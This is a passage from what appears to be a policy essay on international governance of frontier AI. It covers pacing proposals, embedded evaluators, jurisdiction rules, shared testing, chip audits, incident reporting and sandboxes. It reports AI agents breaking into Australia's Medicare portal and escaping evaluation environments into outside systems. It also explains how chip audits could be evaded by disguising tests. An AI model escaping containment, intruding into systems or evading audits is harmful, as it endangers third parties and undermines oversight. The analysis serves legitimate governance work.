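Experience since 2022 suggests that chip limits slow outsiders more than they stop them. Chinese companies trained models on rented machines in South-East Asia, and their best open-weight model is only a few months behind the leading closed ones. The Secure Chips Agreement would make renting harder by requiring Malaysia to have an approved system of supervision before importing the chips. But Belfield accepts that the case for his plan would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or to spread the work over many sites.

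### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts with companies instead of countries. He wants developers to slow the rate at which their models become more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
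2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that these evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. For the third step, Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. He expects it to be harder to agree on a shared duty to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a limit on how fast AI systems can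 improve their own successors.

Embedded evaluators cover activities that most current law omits, including internal use. Their access also depends on the company rather than the location, so if a developer moved a test from California to Abu Dhabi, an evaluator with a company laptop might still see it. But a company that volunteers access can also restrict it, and its commitment does not bind competitors.

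In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei added an outline for American legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research better ones. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

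A mandatory 90-day wait would give developers much more reason to relocate than any current AI law does. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about half that time. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies can also do internal research far from their customers, so the rule would have to apply to American companies abroad. The government's power to control exports of model weights would help enforce it.

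### The White House and other critics

The White House accord of September 2026 is partly a reply to Amodei and partly a weaker version of his first step. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

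President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks treated the accord as the solution, while Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord covers work before release, but only at six companies and with no penalty. The administration has also rejected global governance of AI, so Amodei's third step has little American support beyond the dialogue with China.

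Some of his competitors don't want coordination at all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that each company can set its own pace and that the threat of liability already gives it reason to be careful (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Liability works only if victims can trace the harm, find a court with power over the company, and recover enough money. After a large disaster caused by a secret foreign test, they might be unable to do any of these. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that developers use, says that market forces are enough.

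Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports Amodei's direction and suggests a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American securities firms regulate themselves. The industry would probably fund it, so that it could afford expert staff and enough computers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Elon Musk would instead give competitors a week or two to review each new model. Competitors have the expertise and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

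Another criticism is that a coalition of democracies is too narrow. Satya Nadella of Microsoft wants broad representation of countries and academic fields. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends that a body wider than any one coalition, with the United Nations involved, certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. People in every country would then have some say in risks that could affect them. But wide membership can delay agreement. In the talks on autonomous weapons, a few military powers have held up binding rules for years.

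### Auditing how developers work

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit how developers build and deploy frontier systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If this is right, regulators can act before a product is finished, and the rules can cover internal use. But auditors need access to the company, and a government that stays out of the agreement can refuse to let them in. Audits therefore help much more with activities that existing agreements leave out than with countries that haven't joined.

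| Proposal | Treaty not yet in force | State stays outside | Activity left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries | Members can start alone if their market is large enough | Loses sales and perhaps chips | Depends on the standard; import limits miss unsold models |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Chip exporters can start with existing controls | Loses advanced chips | Covers large training runs, but probably not small tests |
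| Amodei's three steps | Companies can begin without a treaty | Relies on persuasion and export controls | Evaluators can examine training and internal use |
| Audits of the development process | National law could require them | Can refuse auditors | Can cover all work before release |

### A developer in two countries

Each proposal has to define what triggers a duty. Suppose a developer based in country A, which has joined an agreement, trains a model in country B, which has not, and sells it in both. Country A requires an independent review before a risky training run and a safety evaluation before release.

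| If A's rule depends on | Training in B | Sale in A | Sale in B | The developer never sells the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No duty | Evaluation | No duty | No duty, unless it runs the model in A |
| The developer's home | Review | Evaluation | Evaluation | The review is still required |
| Market access | No duty at the time, but A can demand records before sale | Evaluation | No duty | No duty |

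A territorial rule gives the developer a reason to train in B. The developer's engineers might control the run from A, and A could treat that as conduct on its own territory, but the law would have to make this clear.

The home-state rule is the only one of the three that always applies to an unsold model. It has two weaknesses, foreign subsidiaries and the lack of inspections abroad. A can reduce the first by making the parent company responsible for every company it controls, and the second by requiring the parent to keep its test records in A, where officials can read them.

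A market-access rule also applies to foreign companies, including one based in B. But A sees the records only when the developer wants to sell there, and by then any dangerous training run is over. The threat of losing A's market might still deter the developer from starting one.

Country A would therefore do best to combine a home-state rule with a market-access rule. That would still not cover a developer based in B that never sells in A. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that British law should also apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain. Such a clause might have given Australia a claim over the OpenAI agent that broke into its Medicare portal, although OpenAI could have argued that it did not foresee the breach.

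Thresholds for computing power or company size determine which developers are important enough to regulate, wherever they are. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring outside tests of models above a compute threshold and letting the government block a release. The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the developer's size, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A compute threshold can miss a small model that its developer has greatly improved after training, and a size threshold based on earnings can miss a new company with a dangerous model and few customers.

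To address companies' internal use of AI, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that large developers send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, with updates within four business days of a material change. If the reports included where each company does this research, the government would have a baseline before it imposed any limit and could later see whether the work had moved.

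### When one country can accept another's tests

Requiring separate tests in every country would duplicate developers' work, but having each country accept any other's approval would let developers choose the easiest regulator. Caputo and colleagues suggest that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. The other EU countries had a similar safeguard when the Netherlands approved Tesla's driving system. A country can also accept foreign test results but draw its own conclusions, since governments may disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

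Coordinated testing rules require tests that different countries run in the same way. The international network of government AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Commission, has been working on shared methods. The United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore were among the founders, but China was not. In 2025 the institutes jointly tested models in ten languages, and then tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They ran the agent tests mainly to study the method, not to rank the models. At the end of that year the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

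Small differences in method can reverse a test result. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a test computer each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will usually report that the agent failed, while one that allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Both reports would be accurate, but a regulator comparing them might think the model had become far more dangerous.

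Secrecy limits how much the institutes can share. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examinations of securities firms have never produced information with national security value. But a test that shows how a model breaks into a power grid could help an attacker, so an institute might tell a partner that a model failed without explaining how. The partner would then find the result hard to check.

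The network has no legal power over developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let the institutes oversee audits of large models, information security and company governance, and pause development if the risk is unacceptable. Belfield also wants to build his agency out of the network. Either plan would turn a group of scientific bodies into a regulator, and governments that willingly compare test methods may not accept that.

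Evaluators' capacity also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines an American framework that would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluation could not block the release. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. A country that relied on such an evaluation would have to check that the evaluators had finished it.

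### Which countries have to start

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better, although the group had earlier published a plan that put international coordination first.

The distribution of computing power favours starting in the United States, which has about three quarters of the total in known AI supercomputers. If a treaty applied the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold for taking effect to this computing power, the United States alone would meet it, and no group of countries could meet it without the United States. A treaty that also required China would cover about 90%, but either country could stop it from taking effect, as any of the 44 states named in the nuclear test ban treaty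 can.

A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by introducing its duties in stages. Incident reporting and shared test methods could start with any small group of members, since neither puts a developer far behind its competitors. Limits on the pace of research could wait until both the United States and China had accepted them.

### Reporting incidents across borders

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least four weeks after its security team recorded it. If ARI's four-business-day limit also applied to incidents, the company would have had less than a week to report it. Incident reports should also go to a named official in the affected country instead of a public inbox. The planned channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia.

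A deadline works only if companies know what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a 2022 American law on cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A simple rule for AI tests would cover any case in which a system enters an outsider's computers without permission, whether or not it does damage. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four such cases, in which its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

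### Checking compliance

Belfield describes one way to look for secret training. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. If 1% of a site's chips are being used for such a run, and each challenge works reliably, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. If a secret test uses only 0.1% of the chips, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 challenges to get back to 95%.

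The auditor also learns only that a chip is busy, not what it is computing, so a developer could record a dangerous test as ordinary customer work and pass the audit. Embedded evaluators have a better chance of noticing such a test, but only at a company that admits them. Chip checks are therefore more useful against large hidden training runs, and evaluators against small tests. Neither can find chips that a government has hidden from the auditors.

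### Objections to common rules

Trade pressure could hurt poorer countries that have no frontier developers. A certification scheme might require a regulator they cannot afford, and a ban on chip exports would then deprive their universities and hospitals of computers. Belfield's threshold reduces this problem, since he expects it to affect only five to ten of the world's largest companies. Members could also exempt small purchases of chips and help pay for new regulators, much as the Montreal Protocol's richer parties paid into a fund for poorer ones.

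Newcomers also need an incentive to join. Belfield's proposed agency would promote research and wider access to AI. Caputo and colleagues suggest free evaluations and safety certificates for developers of open models, who might otherwise avoid a regulator. These offers cost much less than denying chips to half the world, but they will not attract a country that hopes to earn billions from tests that members forbid.

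Another objection is that a single set of rules would prevent governments from learning which rules work. In response, Amodei proposes that United States federal law mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further. A treaty could take the same approach. It could also exempt trials that mainly put a country's own residents at risk, such as those of driverless taxis. Varying the rules is less useful for a system that could spread across the internet, because the first failure might affect everyone.

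The most serious objection is that a bloc without the United States or China would bind too few developers. Amodei's coalition of democracies would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such a coalition would control most of the world's AI computing power if it included the United States. Otherwise, its members would mostly be customers, who could demand safety checks on what they buy but would have little influence over internal research in California or Beijing.

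China might accept some limits for its own safety. Amodei argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage if AI's self-improvement slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is weaker on verification, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but nobody can see from outside a data centre how quickly its models are improving.

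### Supervised trials that do not become havens

A country can allow risky trials without becoming a testing haven if it supervises them properly. In a regulatory sandbox, officials let selected companies try a new product for a limited time under supervision. Some financial regulators also relax their rules for participants. Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2016, and 19 EU countries had a sandbox for financial technology by 2024, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025).

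The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI but does not let them suspend the law. A company and the authority agree on a plan for the trial, and officials can stop it if they cannot reduce a serious risk. The company remains liable for harm to other people, but it does not face fines under the Act if it follows the plan in good faith. It also gets advice, and officials know more about the trial than they otherwise would. Arizona's officials, by contrast, knew little about Uber's cars before the fatal crash.

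Ahern still sees a risk of "sandbox arbitrage". National authorities may interpret the same law differently, and each government hopes that an early sandbox will attract AI companies. A developer could then choose the authority with the most generous interpretation. She wants the European Commission and the EU's AI Board to issue common rules and guidance to prevent this.

The opposite problem is that companies may not join sandboxes. Participation is voluntary, and Ahern points out that a company has to share confidential information without any relaxation of the rules. It does not even gain a legal presumption that its system complies. Governments could make sandboxes more attractive by cutting safety requirements, but that would turn them into testing havens.

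A faster decision would be a better incentive. A quick permit covering a series of similar drone designs might have kept more of Amazon's test flights in the United States. Other countries could also agree to consider results from a sandbox, so a company would not have to repeat the whole trial in each market.

There is little research on how well sandboxes work. Studies of financial technology have found that venture investment rose after countries introduced sandboxes, but running them takes a lot of officials' time and directly helps only the companies inside. The EU's AI sandboxes are mainly for products such as hiring software, where officials can limit harm by limiting the number of job applicants in a trial. That would not be enough for a frontier agent that can break into computers, because even one participant with an internet connection could put people in other countries at risk.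 Before the trial began, officials would have to check that the agent could not leave the test system.
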